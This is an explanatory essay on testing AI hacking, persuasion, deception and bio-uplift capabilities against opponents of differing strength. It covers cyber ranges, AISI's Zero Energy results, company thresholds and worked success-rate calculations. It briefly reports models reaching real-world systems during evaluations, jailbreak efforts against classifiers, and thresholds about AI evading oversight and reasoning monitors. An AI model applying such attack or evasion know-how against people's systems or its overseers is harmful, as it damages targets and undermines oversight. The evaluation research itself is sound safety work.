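# Measuring AI capabilities whose danger depends on the strength of the opponent

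## What it means to measure a capability against an opponent

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on a simulated network of six machines. The attacker took 6 of 6 targets when nobody was defending the network, but 0 of 6 when a second AI agent defended all of it.

The attacker was equally capable in both runs. Developers and governments now test AI systems for hacking, persuasion, deception, help with biological work and other abilities that are dangerous only to the extent that they overcome an opponent. An opponent here is whatever the AI system, or the person it helps, must overcome: a defender, an audience, a detector, or an obstacle such as a hard laboratory procedure or a supplier who screens orders.

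### Success as a function of attacker, opponent and conditions

Most familiar AI tests set fixed tasks. An equation is the same for every solver, and it doesn't change from year to year or while the solver works. If a model solves 90 of 100 equations, anyone can read the equations to judge what that score means. Studying the test set helps less when a model breaks into 90 of 100 test networks, because the networks people care about are different ones, and their owners patch them, monitor them and rebuild them after a break-in.

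The distinction between fixed tasks and opponents is not perfectly sharp, because scores on fixed tasks depend on the tasks too. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) models performance as an interaction between a system's capabilities and the features of each task, and applies this method to 68 contestants in the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition for AI agents. An opponent has a difficulty level like any other task, but it may also respond during the attempt, and it may have changed by the time anyone relies on the result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this last point about danger thresholds, which it expects developers to keep revising, partly because the infrastructure around AI systems is adapting too.

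So the quantity to estimate has three arguments:

p(attacker, opponent, conditions) = the probability that the attacker reaches a stated goal.

The attacker is whoever makes the attempt, either an AI system acting alone or a person with an AI system's help. The term also covers a persuader or a laboratory novice, though the word fits them badly. Conditions are everything else a tester can vary: time, computing budget, tools, what the attacker knows at the start, and whether it starts inside or outside the network.

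A success rate reported as a property of the attacker alone still depends on the opponent the tester chose, but the reader no longer knows which opponent that was. Given the two results from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a tester could produce nearly any score by changing the mix of opponents. A test set split evenly between undefended and fully defended copies of that network would give 50%, and one with nine undefended copies for each defended copy would give 90%.

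An AI system still has a capability of its own even when its score depends on the opponent, but that capability is a pattern of results, and a single score is only one point in it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability in roughly this way, as a model's stable pattern of performance across structured conditions. It treats one failed item as an observation that may come from an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer. For an ability that needs an opponent, the relevant pattern is how the probability of success changes as the opponent gets stronger.

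### Success rates, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

A success rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal against a stated opponent. In hacking, testers usually measure it in one of two set-ups.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained puzzle in which the solver must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to reach a hidden string of text, called the flag. A cyber range is larger. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Many ranges are static opponents, meaning they do not change in response to the attack. The vulnerable machines sit idle and nobody patches them. An active defender is a person, team or AI agent that watches for an attack and responds while it is under way.

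The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both set-ups. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of expert-level CTFs. AISI also tested the model on a range called The Last Ones, which involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

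That is a success rate of 30%, though with only ten attempts the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The model also completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. Both figures come from the same attempts against the same opponent, but they differ because the first counts full takeovers of the network and the second counts completed steps. The results also depend on the test conditions. AISI gave the model network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit.

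Which side appears to be winning can depend on how success is defined. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI agents against each other in contests that combine attack and defence. Defending agents patched their systems successfully 54.3% of the time, while attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' advantage disappeared when a successful defence also had to meet operational constraints.

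### The opponent in each domain

| Domain | What the attempt is for | Opponent | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Control of machines or data | The defended network, including its configuration, its monitoring tools and anyone who responds | Only if a person or an automated defence responds |
| Persuasion | A change in what people believe or do | The audience, with its knowledge and its reasons for doubt | Yes, people can argue back or grow wary |
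| Deception | Dishonest behaviour that passes as honest | The detector, which is the person or system that must tell the two apart | Yes, if it can ask further questions or its designers revise it |
| Help with biological work | A working result in the laboratory | The difficulty of the work, plus controls on supplies | The difficulty does not; the controls can |

Biology differs from the other domains because laboratory difficulty does not adapt to the people trying to overcome it. A novice may fail a procedure by handling a sample badly, but the procedure does not get harder after someone succeeds. Supply controls are closer to a defender, since a supplier can check orders for dangerous DNA sequences and tighten the checks when customers find a way around them.

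Laboratory difficulty still belongs with the other opponents because it also limits what someone can do with a model's output. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that even if a language model can generate the molecular structure of a virus, someone still needs a laboratory to make it. How much danger the output adds therefore depends on the obstacles between it and a result, and the tester decides how many of them to include. A written quiz leaves out the manual work, and a laboratory trial with the materials already on the bench leaves out the need to get them from a supplier. Because a laboratory procedure doesn't adapt, a tester can use the same one again next year and know that it hasn't become harder in response to earlier attempts.

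Because the person does the physical work, biological tests often measure uplift: the improvement in people's performance with AI help, compared with similar people who have only ordinary resources. In the notation above,

uplift = p(person with AI, opponent, conditions) − p(similar person without AI, opponent, conditions).

Random assignment makes the two groups similar. If participants chose their own group, the keener or more skilled ones might pick the AI, and the measured difference would partly reflect their keenness or skill. "Ordinary resources" usually include the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants in the comparison group may use commercial AI tools after hours. If the AI helps at all, both problems shrink the measured difference.

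*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting uses of the word "uplift". A RAND paper uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the change from one model version to the next. Researchers also disagree about method. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that, after a trial run with volunteers, the researchers abandoned formal hypothesis testing for such studies and preferred to describe in detail how AI changes what participants do.

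Since uplift is a difference, it depends on the opponent in a way that a plain success rate does not. If the task is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds, or so hard that nearly everyone fails, uplift will be near zero however good the AI is. Something like this may have happened in an earlier study at RAND, a US research organisation. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in that study had eight hours and 2025 chatbots to help them with hacking challenges. The uplift was statistically insignificant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges, with or without AI. The team then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with little human guidance. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The comparison is not clean because the agent ran on newer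 models, but it shows that a small uplift did not mean the challenges would be safe from AI for long.

### Capability, safeguards and harm

Reports on AI models often conflate what a model can do, what it does with its safeguards on, and what harm results in the world, though these can differ greatly.

Testers who want to know what a model can do generally remove its safeguards. Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, and its own models show how much safeguards can alter a result. In June 2026 it launched one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. With these classifiers on, Fable made no progress on the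 company's cyber tasks. The 5.2 versions, which Anthropic released in November 2026, keep the same division.

Fable's score of zero reflects the effect of the classifiers. The model still has the skills, as the sale of Mythos to defenders shows. The score was also measured without any attempt to evade the safeguards. For someone who does try to evade them, the safeguards are another opponent, so a result against them needs the same labelling as a result against any other opponent. At launch, outside testers had found no universal jailbreak (a single technique that defeats the safeguards on all kinds of request) for long tasks, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

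The distinction applies less to models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that evaluators should judge such a model by what a well-resourced user could train it to do, since further training can remove its safeguards.

Real-world harm is even further removed from test results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) separates the effort needed to evade a model's safeguards, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the expected harm if it does. Classifiers increase the effort needed. Societal measures, such as configuring critical infrastructure to resist attack, affect the other two. A success rate measured in a test is evidence only about the probability of success, and taking over the network of a company with good backups may do little damage.

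Tse and colleagues also account for this in their thresholds, because a capability that is tolerable in one society can be intolerable in another, depending on how well the public spots misinformation, how strong cyber defences are and whether DNA suppliers check orders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise locates risk both in the model and in its interactions with people, institutions and other technologies. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be strengthening defenders, an offsetting effect that attack-only tests leave out.

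### Two opposite errors

A test against a weak opponent overstates the danger to strong targets. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alerts. In April 2026, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AI attackers have since improved. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved AISI's hardest range, which contained no planted flaw. The same caution applies to this result, which is evidence about targets like that range.

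A test against a strong opponent doesn't show the danger to weak targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation of an OpenAI model, found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, and OpenAI words its own "Critical" cyber threshold in terms of hardened systems. But Irregular still judged that the model could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems, because it consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of other targets. Many real systems are poorly defended, and Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

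Both errors come from treating a bound as an estimate. If success becomes less likely as opponents get stronger, with the attacker and conditions held constant, then the success rate against one opponent is an upper bound on the rate against stronger opponents and a lower bound on the rate against weaker ones. This is also true of a middling opponent, so testing against one does not avoid the problem. The assumption that stronger opponents lower the success rate can fail, because an opponent may be strong in some ways and weak in others. A company may have excellent monitoring and one forgotten server with a default password, and whether it counts as a strong or weak opponent then depends on what the attacker tries first.

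## Deciding which opponents the test should represent

A success rate against one opponent only bounds the rates against others, so a tester has to decide early which real targets the result should represent. The decision takes four steps, and their order matters because a tester who starts from a convenient test network will be tempted to look for a harm that fits it.

1. Name the harm. "Cyberattack" is too broad to be useful, but "a criminal group encrypts hospital records and demands a ransom" will do.
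2. Name the targets that the attacker would choose. For the ransom, that is any hospital likely to pay. For a blackout, it may be a handful of grid operators.
3. Describe how strong those targets are, using things that someone could check: how many weeks they take to install a security update, whether anyone reads alerts at night, whether a stolen password is enough to log in. Estimate how common each level of strength is.
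4. Choose opponents that span the range, including one that the AI system will probably beat and one that it probably won't.

The same steps work outside hacking. If the worry is that an AI agent will slip a flaw into its developer's code, the opponents are the people and automated monitors that review that code. If the worry is that a novice will make a known pathogen, the harm determines which laboratory procedures matter and whether the novice must get materials past a supplier's checks.

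For the second step, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence team had catalogued. They selected seven typical attack sequences, giving priority to those whose harm would be greatest and most likely, and then built 50 challenges covering different stages of an attack. The collection is meant to vary the target environment, from cloud systems to critical infrastructure, but some cloud systems are much better defended than others, so a tester who copies this method still has to decide how well defended each target should be. The records show whom attackers targeted with the AI they had at the time, so the expected future attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues also want to include have to come from judgement.

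### A worked example

Suppose that nine in ten organisations fall to 1% of an AI system's attempts, and the other one in ten fall to 60%. (These numbers are invented.) The average is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

If the attacker tries 1,000 organisations once each, it should expect 9 break-ins among the 900 strong organisations and 60 among the 100 weak ones. The weak organisations are a tenth of the targets but account for 87% of the 69 break-ins.

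An attacker who can tell which organisations are weak will attack only those and succeed 60% of the time. Real attackers can't identify weak targets perfectly, so their success rate will often be between 6.9% and 60%. Suppose a scan flags 80% of the weak organisations but also 10% of the strong ones. Out of 1,000 organisations, it flags 80 weak and 90 strong. Attacking each of those 170 once produces about 49 break-ins, a success rate of 29%. This fairly mediocre scan quadruples the success rate, even though the AI system is no better at breaking in.

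Now suppose the attacker wants one particular organisation, and it is a strong one. A single attempt has a 1% chance. If the attacker tries 100 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Attempts are independent if each has the same 1% chance of success whatever happened in the earlier ones. If they are not independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts may be lower or higher than independence implies. If one strong organisation in a hundred has a flaw that the AI system always finds, and the other 99 have none, a test that attacks each organisation once would show a 1% success rate. But the chance of breaking into a randomly chosen organisation would still be 1% after 100 attempts. If instead the attacker has 100 candidate passwords and exactly one works, each guess has a 1% chance in advance, but trying all 100 is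 certain to succeed. So a 1% success rate per attempt is compatible with anything from 1% to 100% over 100 attempts, and a tester can only find out which by attacking the same target repeatedly. Real defenders and attackers also learn from earlier attempts. A defender may block the attacker after a few failures, while the attacker may use those failures to map the network.

Which figure to use depends on the harm:

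- For mass crime, 60% is the right starting point, since criminals who want money don't much care who pays it. The figure is lower if they search badly, and 6.9% if they attack at random.
- For a named target, such as a defence contractor that a foreign spy agency wants to get into, the attacker can't switch to someone easier. The tester should start from 1% and ask how many attempts the attacker can afford. The 63% figure applies only to 100 independent attempts.
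- For a national average, 6.9% is right if attacks fall evenly. The expected number of break-ins doesn't depend on independence, but the spread around it does. If most strong organisations use the same remote-access software, one new flaw in it could open nearly all of them at once. The average also counts a bakery the same as a power company, so a government would want to weight it by damage.

### How company frameworks describe the opponent

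AI developers publish frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. When a threshold specifies an opponent, it partly determines which opponents the test should represent.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits" of every severity. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

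Both conditions depend on the word "hardened", which means configured to resist attack but has no agreed standard. One condition for the lower "High" level is about "reasonably hardened targets". The alternative, automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities, doesn't specify a level of defence. Scales for grading defences exist, but the thresholds don't refer to any, so a tester has to decide what separates a hardened target from a reasonably hardened one. The tester must also decide how many systems count as "many". A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests.

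OpenAI connects its High level with a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, and Critical with catastrophe from, for example, the hacking of military or industrial systems. Ordinary targets therefore suit a test for High, and very well-defended ones suit a test for Critical. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical wording, although Irregular recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The wording may not last, because OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

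Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, instead defines its cyber threshold as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This specifies an amount of harm but no defender. Estimating expected harm from a test result still requires assumptions about the defenders, and readers are less likely to notice these than a defender named in the threshold.

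Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. None of these is specifically about hacking or persuasion, but the threshold for novel weapons is unusually clear about the obstacle, which is scarce human expertise. It concerns models that can replace that expertise, so that a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Participants in a test based on this threshold should therefore resemble that team and lack such a specialist.

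The table compares the wording. OpenAI's persuasion and deception entries come from a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | "Reasonably hardened" targets at High, "hardened" ones at Critical | No specific threshold | Added harm at severe scale; no defender specified |
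| Biology | High: a novice making a known threat. Critical: an expert making a novel one, or a model completing the work without people | People with basic technical training making known weapons; well-funded teams making novel ones without a rare specialist | Actors with low to medium resources, in "reference scenarios" |
| Persuasion | Exploratory; no audience specified | No specific threshold | Exploratory; substantial change in beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", no audience specified |
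| Deception | Exploratory; evading several evaluation methods, including monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Sabotage by AI systems with a moderate capacity for subterfuge; no detector specified | Getting around "basic oversight mechanisms" |

In biology, the companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 for its novel-weapons threshold, and Google assumes no generative AI. A trial whose comparison group uses today's AI-equipped search engines matches none of these baselines.

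Persuasion is the least settled of the four. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release, and Google calls its threshold exploratory. Someone testing persuasion therefore has to choose the audience with almost no guidance from the frameworks.

### Weakest, typical or strongest

Testers can rarely afford the whole range of opponents, and there are decent arguments for starting at any point in it.

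Attackers look for weak targets, so much of the harm from a new capability will probably affect them first, and testing against weak opponents gives the earliest warning. Such a test can also help rule out stronger capabilities, because a model that can't break into a neglected network is unlikely to break into a well-run one. OpenAI similarly says that some of its routine evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. However, capable models soon beat every weak opponent, and the test then can't distinguish between them.

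A single typical opponent can give a badly misleading forecast of total harm, even though typical opponents appeal to people who want such a forecast. In the worked example, the typical organisation is a strong one, so a tester who built an accurate copy of it would find that 1% of attempts succeed, when the true average is 6.9%. Attempts don't succeed 6.9% of the time against any organisation in that population, so no single opponent would give the right average. To get it right, a tester needs to test against both kinds of organisation and estimate how common each is.

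One reason to test against strong opponents is that organisations where a break-in could cause a catastrophe, such as power companies and weapons laboratories, have good reason to defend themselves well. If a model succeeds against strong defences, that also suggests it could beat weaker ones. But a tester who waits for a model to beat the best defences will notice the danger late. Google tries to avoid this kind of delay with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

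Weak targets can matter even when the concern is severe harm. OpenAI counts $1 billion of losses from a single incident as a severe risk. A campaign that cost 1,000 small firms $1 million each would reach that amount, if the whole campaign counts as one incident.

If there is money to test against only one opponent, evaluators should choose it based on the harm they are concerned about. An opponent of typical strength is usually the worst choice, because testing against it gives neither an early warning nor much evidence about catastrophic attacks. If there is money for two, a weak and a strong opponent are better than two of medium strength.

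Some people would say that all this is unnecessary for a safety threshold, because a threshold is a trigger and a careful company should plan for the worst case. In their view, averaging the worst result with others can only make it look less serious.

To represent attackers, a tester should give the AI system good tools, a large computing budget and no safeguards, because a determined attacker may use it under the same conditions. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to protecting its models from theft. It recommends that developers of the most capable models plan for the strongest plausible attackers.

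For opponents, though, "the worst case" is ambiguous. It could mean the target that is easiest to break into. Some server somewhere has a default password that lets a simple script get in, so almost every model would cross a threshold set there, and crossing it would trigger nothing useful. The worst case could also mean the target whose loss would do the most damage, which may be very well defended. Suppose a break-in costs $1 million at a weak firm and $1 billion at a strong power company. With the success rates from the example, the expected loss from an attempt is $600,000 at the firm and $10 million at the power company, even though the attempt on the power company is 60 times less likely to succeed. Finding the worst case therefore still requires a description of the targets and what each is worth.

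The objection is also right that a few convincing successes against the kind of target the threshold describes are enough for a company to decide to switch on safeguards, without a national average. The other results help with later decisions, such as which organisations to warn and how urgently.

### Whether opponents should have AI too

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attacker went from six targets to none when an AI agent defended the network, so whether defenders have AI help can decide the result of a test. Real organisations differ greatly in how much of this help they have. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that outside researchers would work alongside its own teams, using its models to test and strengthen its defences. A small hospital probably has nothing like that. In the third step, the tester should therefore include AI help as another property of the targets and estimate how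 many of them have it.

Giving the opponent AI makes it harder to compare results over time. If the tester upgrades both sides whenever a new model comes out, the attacker's success rate may stay level for years while the danger to organisations without AI keeps growing. A better design is to run old and new attackers against the same set of defenders: one without AI, one with last year's model and one with the current model. Each defender's model, permissions and computing budget stay fixed. The tester can then see how much of a change in the success rate came from the attacker and how much from the defender.

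The attacker and defender may not have equally good models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can get advanced AI before strong hacking abilities become widely available. A test meant to represent this period might pair an attacker using a public model with a defender using a restricted one, while a test for the period afterwards should give both sides the stronger model.

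Google's framework recommends a fairly moderate level of protection against theft for models at its cyber threshold, partly because automated cyber-defence and social adaptation might limit the harm if someone stole one. Testing models against defenders who use AI would be a direct way to check whether automated defence limits the harm. For persuasion, the equivalent opponent is an audience that can ask a chatbot whether a claim is true.

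### How soon an opponent goes out of date

Software targets can go out of date within months. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training. It built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public between June and August 2026. During that test the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. The target was therefore weaker than the testers had thought, and it will become less representative of current browsers as V8's maintainers fix the flaws.

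An audience's knowledge of a political issue can change in a week if the issue gets into the news, but laboratory procedures last much longer.

Thresholds also change, so a tester should record which version of a threshold the opponents were meant to match. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, and its policy went through five versions between February and July of that year (Anthropic, 2026). Google reviews its framework at least once a year.

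Rodriguez and colleagues compare their collection of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, and they intend people to keep updating it. The comparison suggests how to do this without losing track of progress. Statisticians price the old and new baskets over the same period before they drop the old one, and a tester can likewise run the same AI system against the old and new opponents. It also helps to keep a reference opponent unchanged, even after it no longer resembles anything in use, so that results from different dates remain comparable.

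Testers can more easily retire an opponent on time if they write down in advance what would make it obsolete. Similarly, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. For a simulated hospital network, the tester's list might include a major update to the login software, or evidence that most hospitals of that size have started using AI to monitor their networks.

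## Testing hacking on networks with no active defenders

The simplest realistic opponent for a hacking test is a cyber range with no active defenders. Adding defenders costs much more, and the result then depends partly on how skilled they are, as Sperisen and colleagues point out. But a range without defenders can still be trivially easy, very hard, or anywhere in between, depending on how its builders set it up.

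### What makes a range easier or harder

| Change to the range | Attacker's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a route to the goal | Up | At least one attack is sure to work |
| Installing security updates | Down | Attacks on published flaws stop working |
| Requiring strong, unique passwords | Down | Passwords are harder to guess, and a stolen one opens fewer machines |
| Adding automated controls, such as antivirus software | Down | They block some of the attacker's tools |
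| Penalising actions that set off alerts | Down | The attacker has to work quietly |
| Adding real users | Either way | Users make mistakes that help attackers, but they also notice odd behaviour |
| Adding machines | Either way | There are more places for a flaw, but also more to search |
| Allowing internet access | Up | The attacker can look up flaws and download tools |
| Starting the attacker inside the network | Up | It doesn't have to break in first |

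A planted route also makes failures easier to interpret, because a model that fails on a range without one may have had no way in. The builders know the steps of the route, so they can give partial credit to a model that completes only some of them.

A range kept unchanged as a reference opponent can get easier for models trained later, because their training data may describe flaws that nobody knew of when the range was new. Testers should therefore record the date of the range's last security updates.

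Real attackers rely on old software and bad passwords, though these might seem too easy for a test of the best AI models. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. A poorly maintained test network is therefore a reasonable model of the organisations that criminals are breaking into now.

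Automated controls may lower the score less than their makers hope. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) put antivirus software on some of their simulated networks. When it detected and removed an AI agent's malicious file, the agent could alter the file and quickly get back in. But the same agents repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services meant to catch intruders, and left warnings in the logs.

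An attacker loses nothing by setting off alerts if the test ignores them. A tester can penalize alerts without hiring defenders by ending a run after a certain number of them. An easier option is to let the attack continue and record when each alert occurred, so that readers can judge when a security team would first have had a chance to notice.

Testers often have a safety reason to cut off internet access, though this probably lowers the score. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A model without internet access can't reach outside systems, but it also can't look up a recently published flaw, as a real attacker would.

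The table gives only the direction of each feature's effect because ranges usually differ in many features at once. To find out how much antivirus software matters, for example, a tester would have to run the same model on two copies of a range that are identical except that only one has the software.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built the 32-step attack route into The Last Ones. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 9.8.

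A larger token budget helped about as much as a better model. Increasing Opus 4.6's budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, raised its average by about six steps to 16, according to AISI. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with the same budget.

The paper describes the relationship as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in the token budget adds roughly the same number of steps. The person running the model needs no particular skill to use more tokens. Weak models benefit less. The Decoder describes an AISI chart on which older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest ones climb steeply past one million tokens. Two testers could run Opus 4.6 on the same range with different budgets and accurately report 9.8 and 16 steps, so anyone comparing their results needs to know the budgets.

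The steps also take different amounts of work. The best single run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but the researchers estimated that these would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. Counting steps made the run look closer to a full takeover than it was. The time estimate is rough, since AISI later put the whole attack at 20 hours.

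In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The first version had completed it in 3 of 10 a month earlier. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would fairly often differ by that much by chance, so these numbers alone are weak evidence of improvement.

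Stronger evidence came from the other range, Cooling Tower, a simulated 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in AISI's paper averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than 3. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

The first version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so AISI couldn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A tester who wants to measure that ability specifically could add a second set of runs that start after the office computers.

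### Zero Energy

By April 2026 AISI expected ranges without defences to soon stop distinguishing between the best models. It then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no planted flaw, and two OpenAI models had solved it by December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger security controls than The Last Ones.

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped with the construction, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists some of the protections:

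- three separate systems of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate use, management and research
- single sign-on
- a dedicated workstation for administrators
- signed or encrypted traffic inside the network
- endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity

Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but without login details for it. AISI gave the model no guidance beyond its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and prove this by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

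| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the budget AISI allowed on The Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, the figure that appeared in headlines.

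The Astra models both scored 100%, so the success rate doesn't show which is better, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as the older model and cost about two fifths as much. Testers can get some further use out of a saturated range by recording time and cost.

Because AISI had planted no route, a tester who ran only Sol couldn't have told whether the model was too weak or the network had no way in. The Astra runs showed there was a way in, which makes Sol's failures more informative. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

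The models also seem to have worked differently because there was no planted route. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. A model can complete a planted route by recognising known weaknesses one after another, so it has less reason to do original research on a range like The Last Ones.

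AISI doesn't give a number for how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The difference is hard to estimate because the two ranges differ in several features at once and AISI has not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy. It plans to, and a result for Mythos Preview would help compare the two scales.

### How Zero Energy differed from a real company

AISI says its results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Irregular's result on "fully hardened" targets was less alarming, but the two findings are compatible because each evaluator built its own targets. It is at least clear what "hardened" meant on Zero Energy, because AISI published both the protections and the gaps in them.

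Some of the gaps made the range easier. No person or AI agent responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login details, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. This may have made the test easier, since the goal was to recover a password, but measuring the effect would require a rerun with the features on. The software's updates dated from before September 2026, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Many real organisations are at least that far behind on updates, but a well-run one might not be.

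AISI also ran the models without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the released version. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

Other differences could have raised or lowered the score. Zero Energy had no cloud systems, no real users and none of the old equipment that real companies accumulate, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. Thesis9 notes that this left fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The lack of cloud systems also limits which organisations the range represents, since most rely on cloud services to manage logins. AISI itself calls a network with no cloud services unusual.

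AISI also misconfigured a router in the range, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. It still had no login details, but AISI says the models effectively started as if they had already broken into the network.

The mistake arguably made the test more realistic, since real companies misconfigure routers too, and a model that exploits an accidental flaw has shown a useful skill. But the results don't show whether the models could have got in if the router had worked as AISI intended, and many companies do configure their routers correctly.

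AISI plans to deal with this by testing two starting points separately on the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold inside. The two tests measure different parts of the same probability:

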